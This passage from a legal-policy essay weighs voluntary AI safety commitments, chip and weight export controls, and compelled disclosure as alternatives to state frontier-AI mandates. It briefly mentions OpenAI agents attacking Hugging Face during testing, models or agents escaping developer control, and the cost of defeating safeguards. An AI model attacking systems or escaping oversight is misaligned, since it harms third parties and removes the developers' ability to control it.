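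The July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any on the market, so it did not cover a company's next model if that model only matched its rivals'. In September, the White House changed the commitments to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best, but it never set up a way to check whether companies complied.

Sixteen companies made more specific promises at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government, each would publish a safety framework by early 2025 stating when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable". If a company could not keep the risk below that level, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the closest the industry has come to offering pre-deployment approval, though each company judges its own model.

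The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies joined later. Twelve companies published safety frameworks, and METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, notes that IBM and Samsung published similar documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, published nothing. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed.

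### How the frameworks changed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

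Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An executive said it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation, which both sides of a lawsuit could quote. The company says the old policy pushed it to build classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and that those safeguards were affordable. But it also says that it could no longer tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for more capable models, and that the federal government had done little. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many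 close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic says it rewrote the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so it may be fairer to say that it withdrew a promise. A court might not care much about the difference, because a promise gives the public little protection if the company can withdraw it when it becomes expensive.

Other parts of the policy became stronger. The policy now requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. In April 2026, according to its log of changes, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of investors, request these reviews and approve the reviewers.

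OpenAI's April 2025 revision was also mixed. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but criticized it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) objected that the framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions. They found that Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause pledges as well.

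Safety mandates have started to affect these documents. The institute links several of the latest updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, so a developer can't credit them all to voluntary effort. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework for its legal duties and says its older one includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. California can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives companies a reason to keep their more ambitious promises out of the document the state enforces.

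### What the compliance studies measured

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each company against them, using evidence it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

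Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the text of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than statements that the company "may consider" something. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action on AI risks, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by June 3, 2026.

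| Study | Lowest score | Middle | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Apple, 13.3% | Mean 53.3%, standard deviation 19.5 points | OpenAI, 83.3% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Cohere, 8% | Median 18% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Future of Life Institute (A+ = 4.3) | Mistral, 0.33 | Mean 1.27 | Anthropic, 2.66 |

The 16 companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House kept only about half of them, but these companies include firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, which the frontier AI laws are not mainly about. The six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74.4 percent, and the other ten averaged 40.7 percent. A developer challenging a frontier AI law would argue that the Forum members' average is the relevant one. The state would have a stronger argument if it cited particular commitments instead of the overall average. Eleven of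 the 16 published no evidence that they had met any part of the commitment to protect model weights, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

The low SaferAI scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their practices. A more useful number for the state may be 51 percent, the score a hypothetical company would get by copying the best of the 12 companies' answers on each criterion. It suggests that the typical company could promise much more by adopting commitments that others have already made. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42.

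The Future of Life Institute's grades are the most recent but the least useful in court. They cover much more than promises, including military work and performance on safety benchmarks. The developer's lawyers would also question the panel's neutrality. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panel members share the institute's concerns about advanced AI, and that Mistral thinks the index penalizes companies that release their model weights.

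All three studies rely mainly on what companies disclose. Disclosures can prove that a company never published a framework or that it deleted a promise from one, but they are much weaker evidence of what happens inside the company. A firm may say nothing about its excellent security, partly to avoid helping thieves, or may ignore its own impressive policy. In the White House study, a score of zero means only that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, and just one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Because the state has the burden of proof, a judge should not treat a company's silence as proof that it broke a promise.

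Evidence of companies' conduct is patchier. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety document, although its draft framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some standard techniques out of others. More seriously, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four developers that had agreed the previous November to let Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) test their models before release had not yet done so. The developer could reply that cooperation has improved, since by late 2026 the institute was testing OpenAI's models with their safeguards switched off.

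FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of defeating safeguards are probably more useful to a state than any of the scores, because Google and xAI, whose safeguards were the cheapest to defeat, had both signed the Seoul commitments.

### From broken promises to a failed alternative

The state has to explain why a legal duty would work better than voluntary measures. Evidence that some companies broke promises doesn't prove that it would, because companies break laws too.

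A single careless company can cause a catastrophe. Suppose six developers each independently have a 90 percent chance of keeping a promise to test for bioweapon capabilities. The chance that all six keep it is about 53 percent (0.9⁶). If a legal penalty raised each company's chance to 98 percent, the chance that all six comply would be about 89 percent. The 98 percent figure is an assumption, and the state would need some basis for it, such as compliance rates under similar laws.

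The state's case is also stronger because the companies' decisions aren't really independent. Several frameworks now let a company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them, so one company's lapse can release others from their promises. A mandate reduces this problem by binding the rivals as well. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pause commitment is strong evidence of the problem, because Anthropic scored highest in two of the three studies and the pressure it described has little to do with bad faith.

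The argument holds only for competitive pressure from companies that the mandate covers. If American developers cut corners because of competition from foreign companies such as DeepSeek, a mandate that binds only American developers leaves much of that pressure in place.

The mandate must also fix the specific failure that the state cites. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. This directly addresses the complaint by Stelling and colleagues that outsiders often can't tell a sensible revision from a retreat because companies don't explain their changes. But the law does not forbid a company to weaken its framework, so it could not have stopped Anthropic from dropping the pause commitment. If a state defended a transparency law by pointing to lost pause pledges, its evidence would support a different and much stricter law.

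The state's case is also weaker because the White House collected promises and then did nothing to find out whether companies kept them. A developer could argue that a government that doesn't check compliance hasn't seriously tried voluntary measures, much as Massachusetts had hardly used its existing laws. The state's best response is probably that it could not make companies open their records without legal authority. But it could at least have asked, and a refusal would have been useful evidence.

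### Stronger encouragement

*Playboy* makes the state's task harder, because the alternative the Court accepted there was an improved version of a scheme that hardly anyone had used. A developer would likewise propose better voluntary commitments than those of 2023. Wang and colleagues suggest specific promises suited to each company's role, with a public report after six months on what the company did. Governments could also give companies a reason to sign. The White House and Seoul commitments carried no legal reward for keeping a promise or penalty for breaking one.

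Government purchasing is the most direct incentive. A state could buy AI services only from companies that publish a framework and let an outside auditor check it. Because a company usually sells much the same model to everyone, a test done to win a government contract would help protect the public too. The federal rules on synthetic DNA already attach similar conditions to research funding.

Governments can also use their buying power in ways that undermine safety. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and the company lost the contract when it refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. California can't control what the Pentagon demands. It controls only its own budget, which is small compared with the revenue of the largest developers. A developer challenging a federal mandate could argue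 more strongly that government purchasing is a less restrictive alternative, because Congress can set the terms of federal contracts.

A safe harbor would protect a company from some lawsuits if the company met a voluntary standard. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses that follow a recognized cybersecurity standard a legal defense in lawsuits over data breaches. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a similar defense for AI developers certified by private bodies.

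A safe harbor's incentive is only as strong as the threat of the lawsuits it removes, so it would do little to prevent losses far larger than the company could pay. It also takes claims away from victims. That is awkward for a developer who proposes liability and voluntary standards together, since a safe harbor for following the standards would remove part of the liability.

The Constitution also limits how governments can encourage voluntary commitments. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups receiving money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the funded program. Contract terms about the model a state buys are therefore safer than terms about everything else the company publishes. Officials also cannot threaten companies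 into making such commitments. *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) confirmed that the First Amendment forbids officials to coerce private companies in order to suppress speech.

A legislature planning a mandate should still consider these incentives and record why they would not be enough. California found that developers reported inconsistently when they had little encouragement, but they might have behaved differently with a large contract or legal protection at stake. The lack of evidence on this point could decide the case under strict scrutiny. It may not matter under intermediate scrutiny, since the Court in *TikTok* let Congress reject a negotiated security agreement without comparing it closely with the law.

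### Whether developers may agree to slow down

If competition makes it too hard for a company to hold back alone, the obvious improvement is for all of them to do so together. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to hold back collectively. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

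Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in Northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to "pace the frontier," according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

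The suit may fail for lack of an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and four executives who endorse the same idea in public have not necessarily made one. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several developers described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. But that statement asked governments to support a global slowdown, and antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to government.

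A firm agreement among the companies might be illegal even if it were meant to improve safety. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. An agreement to release models more slowly because racing is dangerous looks similar. Successful plaintiffs can collect triple damages, so even a modest risk of losing could deter companies from making such an agreement.

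More limited cooperation carries less antitrust risk. Courts usually weigh the benefits of shared technical standards against any harm to competition, and companies can warn each other about threats without agreeing on when to release models. Antitrust law therefore matters little in a case about SB 53, which requires companies to publish and follow their own policies. It would matter much more if a state required approval before release and a developer proposed replacing that requirement with a joint promise by companies to withhold dangerous models.

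The state would then argue that an illegal agreement isn't an available alternative. Amodei's essay partly supports this, since he wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman disagreed, saying OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption before beginning.

In a case about a federal mandate, the developer has a good reply because Congress wrote the antitrust laws and could exempt safety agreements from them. An exemption would restrict less speech than an approval rule. President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation, but a government can't easily defend a restriction by citing its own refusal to adopt a milder measure.

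A state can't waive federal antitrust law, though under *Parker v. Brown* (1943) and later cases, private companies can avoid federal antitrust liability when the state clearly adopts a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises their conduct. California could try to authorize a joint safety agreement on that basis. But state officials would have to review the agreement and be able to reject its terms, so the companies would still be under state supervision.

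## Export controls on chips and model weights

Since October 2022, the federal government has restricted exports of the advanced chips used to train AI models. A developer challenging a safety mandate could propose stronger export controls as a less restrictive alternative. These controls would keep computing power, and perhaps the most capable models, away from hostile governments, while Americans could still build and publish models without testing them first or asking permission.

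### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. To send a listed item to certain countries or customers, a company needs a license, which BIS can refuse to grant. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the 2022 controls targeted areas in which the United States and its allies had a large lead: advanced chips, the machines that make them, parts for those machines, and chip-design software.

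Some Chinese companies got around the rules by buying chips through subsidiaries in countries that the controls did not cover, and others by renting computing power from data centers abroad. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license to send advanced chips anywhere. The rule would have given 18 allies easy terms and set a presumption of refusal for China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo.

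The rule would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights, as Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes. These controls applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, the same figure California later used in SB 53. They exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, but covered closed models trained abroad on controlled chips. Gibson Dunn called the scope of this claim of authority "breathtaking".

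Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries. The text stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when a new rule repealed most of it, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

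The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to export chips if the exporter knows that a data center, wherever it is, will use them to supply significant computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Exporters also need a license to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Exports to American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.

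"Significant" means more than 12 million units on the government's scale of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40 percent of their top speed, those chips would take roughly ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit makes it hard for a Chinese company to train a frontier model on rented chips but still allows enough computing power to run existing models.

### Why the controls look milder

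A chip conveys no message, so a rule about who may buy one burdens hardly any speech. The government also justifies export controls by citing some of the same dangers that the frontier AI laws address. In its January 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that AI models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers both dangers. A developer could therefore argue that the federal government already pursues the state's goal without regulating what American companies build or publish.

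The overlap is only partial because the controls still in force mainly address foreign military power. BIS justifies the November 2026 rule by citing the threat of rival governments using AI to develop better weapons, spy through computer networks and spread disinformation. California is also worried about a lone attacker in Los Angeles and a model that escapes from the company that trained it.

| Source of harm | Chip controls | Controls on closed weights | Domestic safety mandate |
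|---|---|---|---|
| Misuser in the United States with an American model | No effect | No effect | Covers it |
| Misuser abroad with an account on an American service | No effect | No effect | Covers it |
| Accident at an American developer | No effect | No effect | Covers it |
| Foreign company training its own model | Slow it down | Restrict transfers of closed weights if it used controlled chips | Mostly no effect |
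| Foreign weights already published online | No effect | No effect | Mostly no effect |

Export controls do not apply to the harms in the first three rows, although a safety mandate does not prevent every harm it covers either. The man who blew up a Cybertruck in Las Vegas was already in the United States when he used ChatGPT. The group that attacked about 30 organizations with Claude in 2025 needed accounts, which export controls on chips and weights do not restrict. The January 2025 conditions for approved data centers expressly allowed them to offer access to models over the internet, according to the copy in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own testing.

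A state should therefore find it fairly easy to prove that export controls alone would work less well than a mandate. It could point to whole classes of harm that export controls do not address, so it would not need to estimate how many attacks each measure prevents.

### Smuggling and foreign open models

Export controls also have trouble achieving their aim. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the scale of smuggling. BIS's decision to add five countries because of diversion suggests that the problem has continued. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether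 officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips that involved Nvidia.

Chinese developers have stayed close behind. Both of the open models that the AI Security Institute found to be only a few months behind closed ones on cyber tasks are Chinese, and that gap narrowed while the chip controls were in force. This shows that the controls have not kept capable models from people who would misuse them. Once a Chinese company publishes its weights, anyone in the United States can download them, and American export rules don't restrict imports. The narrowing gap doesn't prove that the controls failed, since it might have closed completely without them.

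Congress could try to ban downloads of foreign model weights, but that would no longer be a mild alternative. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. People who want to study or use foreign weights would raise a similar objection to a download ban.

### Foreign models and the domestic mandate

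The developer can also cite foreign models against the mandate. A mandate on American companies also does little about DeepSeek, and the Court in *Ashcroft* counted COPA's failure to reach foreign websites against the law. If a misuser can get the same help from a Chinese model, the mandate burdens American speech and prevents little harm.

The state's best reply is that the most capable models are still American, so a new danger usually appears in the United States first. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke through the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, are both OpenAI models. In *Ashcroft*, a teenager could find foreign pornography on the same day as American pornography, but a foreign substitute for the latest American model tends to arrive months later, and a mandate can matter a great deal in the meantime.

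The value of a lead over foreign open models depends on how people use the time. Suppose testing reveals a new way for models to break into hospital systems, and hospitals need four months to fix the weakness. If foreign open models catch up after six months, the hospitals finish in time. If they catch up after three, the hospitals are exposed for a month. Chip controls may lengthen the lead, and defenders can learn what to prepare for from mandatory testing and reporting, so the two measures work better together than either does alone. That helps the state more under Breyer's approach, in which a court asks what a law adds to existing measures, than under the *Ashcroft* majority's comparison of each measure by itself.

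The argument about foreign substitutes also does not apply to accidents. If an American company loses control of its own agents, the victims are harmed whether or not a Chinese company has a similar model.

### Encryption and the right to export code

Export controls on model weights may themselves restrict speech, in which case they might not be a less restrictive alternative. The main precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon.

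Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it along with the source code (the human-readable form of the program), which filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a license. The rules counted posting code on the internet as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from getting it.

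In May 1999, the Ninth Circuit held two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that the export licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard too vague to limit them much. They had 90 days to decide but could avoid the deadline by referring a case to the president, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

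The government had argued that code is different because it makes a machine do something. Judge Betty Fletcher answered that "one drop" of function does not remove the protection that expression would otherwise have. She also rejected the idea that an export rule is milder because it affects only foreigners, since the case concerned "Bernstein's right to speak, not the rights of foreign listeners". That reasoning weakens the developer's main argument for weight controls, that they restrict only transfers abroad.

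The decision has little formal authority because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it less than five months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government exempted publicly available encryption source code from licensing (IT Law Wiki, *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*).

The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) set a lasting precedent that the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The government let him export a printed book chapter containing such code but required a license for the same code in electronic form. The court held that judges should consider what code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. It discussed intermediate scrutiny and accepted that national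 security can outweigh speech, but said the government would have to show that the harms were real and that the rule would reduce them. It sent the case back without deciding whether the government had shown this.

A February 2026 decision makes it harder to extend these cases to weights. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes designs for 3D-printed guns, challenged New Jersey's limits on sharing the files. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The judges agreed that some code is speech but excluded "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" (quoted in Bearing Arms, *Third Circuit Code Is Speech Just Not for Guns*, 2026). The company had not given enough facts to show that its files were expressive. In April, the court refused to rehear the case (Knapp, *Third Circuit won’t revisit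 ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, 2026). In an August petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) argued that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code.

Under the Third Circuit's test, a company that copies secret weights to its own data center in Singapore would have a weak speech claim, because it isn't trying to communicate anything. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them would have a much stronger claim. The January 2025 rule roughly followed this distinction by exempting published weights. But the exemption also left open one of the largest gaps in the controls, since someone abroad can misuse published weights without an account or a license. If Congress closed the gap by requiring a license to publish, it would create a system much like the one in *Bernstein*.

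The developer may also contradict itself if it proposes export controls on weights. To get heightened scrutiny for a testing or approval rule, it may argue, as Paradis does, that weights are speech. It can't easily add that the government should license exports of that speech instead. Proposing chip controls is safer because it avoids this contradiction.

### Alternatives that only Congress could enact

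A state can also answer that it could not adopt export controls itself. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law restricting state purchases from companies that did business with Burma, because the law interfered with federal sanctions. A California licensing system for chips bound for China would very likely fail for the same reason. No court seems to have settled whether a challenger to a state AI law can rely on an alternative that only Congress could enact.

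Several precedents favor the state. In *McCullen*, Roberts faulted Massachusetts for neglecting less intrusive tools "readily available to it", and the state or its cities could have used every tool he listed. In *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), Maine defended a ban on importing live baitfish as a protection against parasites. Because the ban discriminated against outside goods, the Commerce Clause required Maine to show that no milder measure was available. The Court held that the "abstract possibility" of developing a test for parasites did not make testing an available alternative. A federal statute that Congress has not passed seems at least as abstract a possibility.

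The developer can cite *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), in which the Court threw out a judge's order restricting news reports before a murder trial. One alternative was to move the trial. Nebraska law allowed a move only to an adjacent county, where people had seen the same coverage, but the Court said such laws must sometimes give way to the right to a fair trial. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), a religious-freedom case with a similar least-restrictive-means test, the Court suggested that the government could pay for employees' contraceptives itself. The defendant, a federal department, would have needed Congress to fund a new program. The Court added that it did not need to rely on that option to decide the case.

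Both cases show that officials can't always defeat an alternative by citing the limits of their office. But in each case, the government that imposed the restriction also controlled the alternative. Nebraska could change its venue law and Congress could fund the department, whereas California can't make Congress act.

The developer's argument from principle is stronger than its argument from precedent. The First Amendment limits the states and Congress equally, and a speaker loses just as much whichever one restricts the speech. If courts considered only alternatives within a state's own powers, a state with few options could restrict speech that Congress would have to leave alone. But the federal government can nearly always do something that a state can't, such as negotiate a treaty. If courts counted every federal alternative, few state laws could survive strict scrutiny, and states would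 have to gather evidence about policies they can't try.

A sensible middle position would count federal measures already in force as less restrictive alternatives and ignore those Congress has not adopted. In *Brown*, the Court relied partly on the video game industry's own rating system, which California had not created, because it was already working. Under this approach, a developer challenging a state mandate could cite the existing chip controls, but not a revived control on weights, an antitrust exemption for safety agreements, or a national DNA-screening law that Congress has yet to pass. The federal government could not defend its own mandate this way and would have to argue that export controls leave gaps.

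## Disclosure duties as the milder rule

When courts strike down a restriction on speech, they often suggest that the government require disclosure instead. A disclosure rule lets the speaker keep speaking and gives the audience more information. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on electric utilities running advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity, partly because the state could have required the advertisements to include information about the efficiency and cost of the service. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court struck down a federal ban on corporate election spending but voted eight to one to uphold rules requiring the spenders to identify themselves. It called disclosure "a less restrictive alternative to more comprehensive regulations of speech".

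A developer challenging a pre-deployment approval rule could likewise offer to publish its test results and release the model on schedule. Supporters of AI regulation also describe disclosure as mild. A brief by a legal advocacy group and 28 scholars and organizations, summarized in S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), calls disclosure the "lightest touch" way to regulate AI.

But a disclosure duty burdens speech too, because it makes a company say something it would rather not. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities. The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and said the state could take the milder step of publishing the financial forms that fundraisers already filed with it. So a state that chooses disclosure over a ban may still have to explain why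 it did not choose something milder.

### Three tests for compelled disclosure

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could discipline him for the omission, because an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding a fact about his services.

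Under *Zauderer*, a court asks whether the required statement is purely factual and uncontroversial, whether it reasonably relates to a legitimate government purpose, and whether the duty is unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Supreme Court refused to strike down disclosure rules merely because one could imagine another way to achieve the same purpose, so a developer gains little by naming a less restrictive alternative if *Zauderer* applies.

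The *Central Hudson* test is harder for the government to meet. The First Amendment does not protect commercial speech that is misleading or promotes something illegal. For other commercial speech, the government must show that its interest is substantial and that the law directly advances that interest and is no more extensive than necessary. In *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), the Court explained that "necessary" requires a reasonable fit, not the mildest possible measure. A milder alternative can help show that the fit is poor, but its existence alone does not defeat the law.

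Strict scrutiny applies to most compelled noncommercial speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that judges disagree about which speech is commercial and when to use *Zauderer*. Some courts apply *Zauderer* to any factual disclosure about a product. A minority of judges would limit it to correcting misleading advertisements. Under that limit, *Zauderer* would rarely apply to AI safety laws, since a state usually wants test results from every large developer, including those that have not misled anyone.

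### How a true statement becomes controversial

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made *Zauderer* harder to use. California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post an accurate notice that the state offered free or low-cost services including abortion. Justice Thomas, writing for a five-justice majority, refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". He thought the notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny, since California could have informed women through its own publicity campaign.

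Lower courts disagree about what makes a fact controversial. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit let Berkeley require cell phone shops to warn that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. Scientists disagreed about the danger, but the judges thought the warning did not force shops to take sides in a heated political dispute. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that courts later blocked cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

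The later approach would be worse for frontier AI laws. Experts who dispute the odds of an AI catastrophe should find it much easier to agree on how often a model refused dangerous requests in a particular test. Thomas said his opinion did not question health and safety warnings "long considered permissible", but American frontier AI disclosures date only from 2025.

### Facts and opinions in the Ninth Circuit

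California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they moderated content, including how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The trial judge upheld the law under *Zauderer*. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit reversed and applied strict scrutiny to the reports on those categories. The judges suggested that a law could require a company to disclose its existing policies. But AB 587 also required companies to address what the court called "intensely debated and politically fraught topics", using categories the state had chosen.

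In *X Corp.*, the judges named smaller disclosures as alternatives. A company could say whether it moderated a category of content without defining the category, or release a sample of deleted posts without explaining why it had deleted them. An AI developer could propose similar alternatives, such as publishing its test scores without interpreting them.

A few weeks earlier, the same court had blocked a reporting duty in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code. The duty required online services to assess whether their products could expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The reports went to the attorney general on request and stayed confidential, but the court still applied strict scrutiny because companies had to give opinions about other people's speech. It named voluntary filters, education for families and existing criminal laws as milder measures.

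The judges added that a duty to report to the government on other kinds of risk might be acceptable. That remark should help a state that wants reports on stolen model weights or agents that escape control. It helps less with the risk that a model will explain how to make a weapon, because that risk involves a user reading something harmful.

In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. According to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675. The trial judge had declined to block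 either law.

| Required report | Test | Milder measures considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own emissions and those from energy it buys | Intermediate | Covering only public companies; state estimates | Duty stays in force |
| Emissions of suppliers, customers and others | Strict | Voluntary reports; state estimates | Probably unconstitutional |
| Climate-related financial risks | Strict | Incentives for voluntary reports; publicizing existing ones; regulating emissions directly | Probably unconstitutional |

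Business groups argued that California could estimate emissions itself as a less restrictive alternative. The court rejected that argument for companies' own emissions but accepted it for their suppliers' emissions, because it applied a different level of scrutiny to each.

The Ninth Circuit treated reports of a company's own emissions as commercial speech because they are factual and useful to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court's comparison of these reports to "product warnings in capital markets". The court did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied. It credited studies in which such mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. California had no comparable evidence for supplier emissions.

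The climate-risk reports were different because companies had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should affect their strategy. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court contrasted such judgments with reports of past emissions. The predictions were not commercial speech, even though investors might well want them. Stempel's *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026) reports that all three judges agreed on this point, and that Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked both laws entirely.

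One of the court's alternatives was a limit on emissions, which a business would normally consider much more intrusive than a duty to write a report. But an emissions limit burdens no speech, so it is the milder measure under the First Amendment. A developer could therefore attack a disclosure law by arguing that California should require better security for model weights instead, even if the developer would hate that requirement. The argument works less well when the proposed alternative is a rule about a model's answers, which may burden speech more than a disclosure does.

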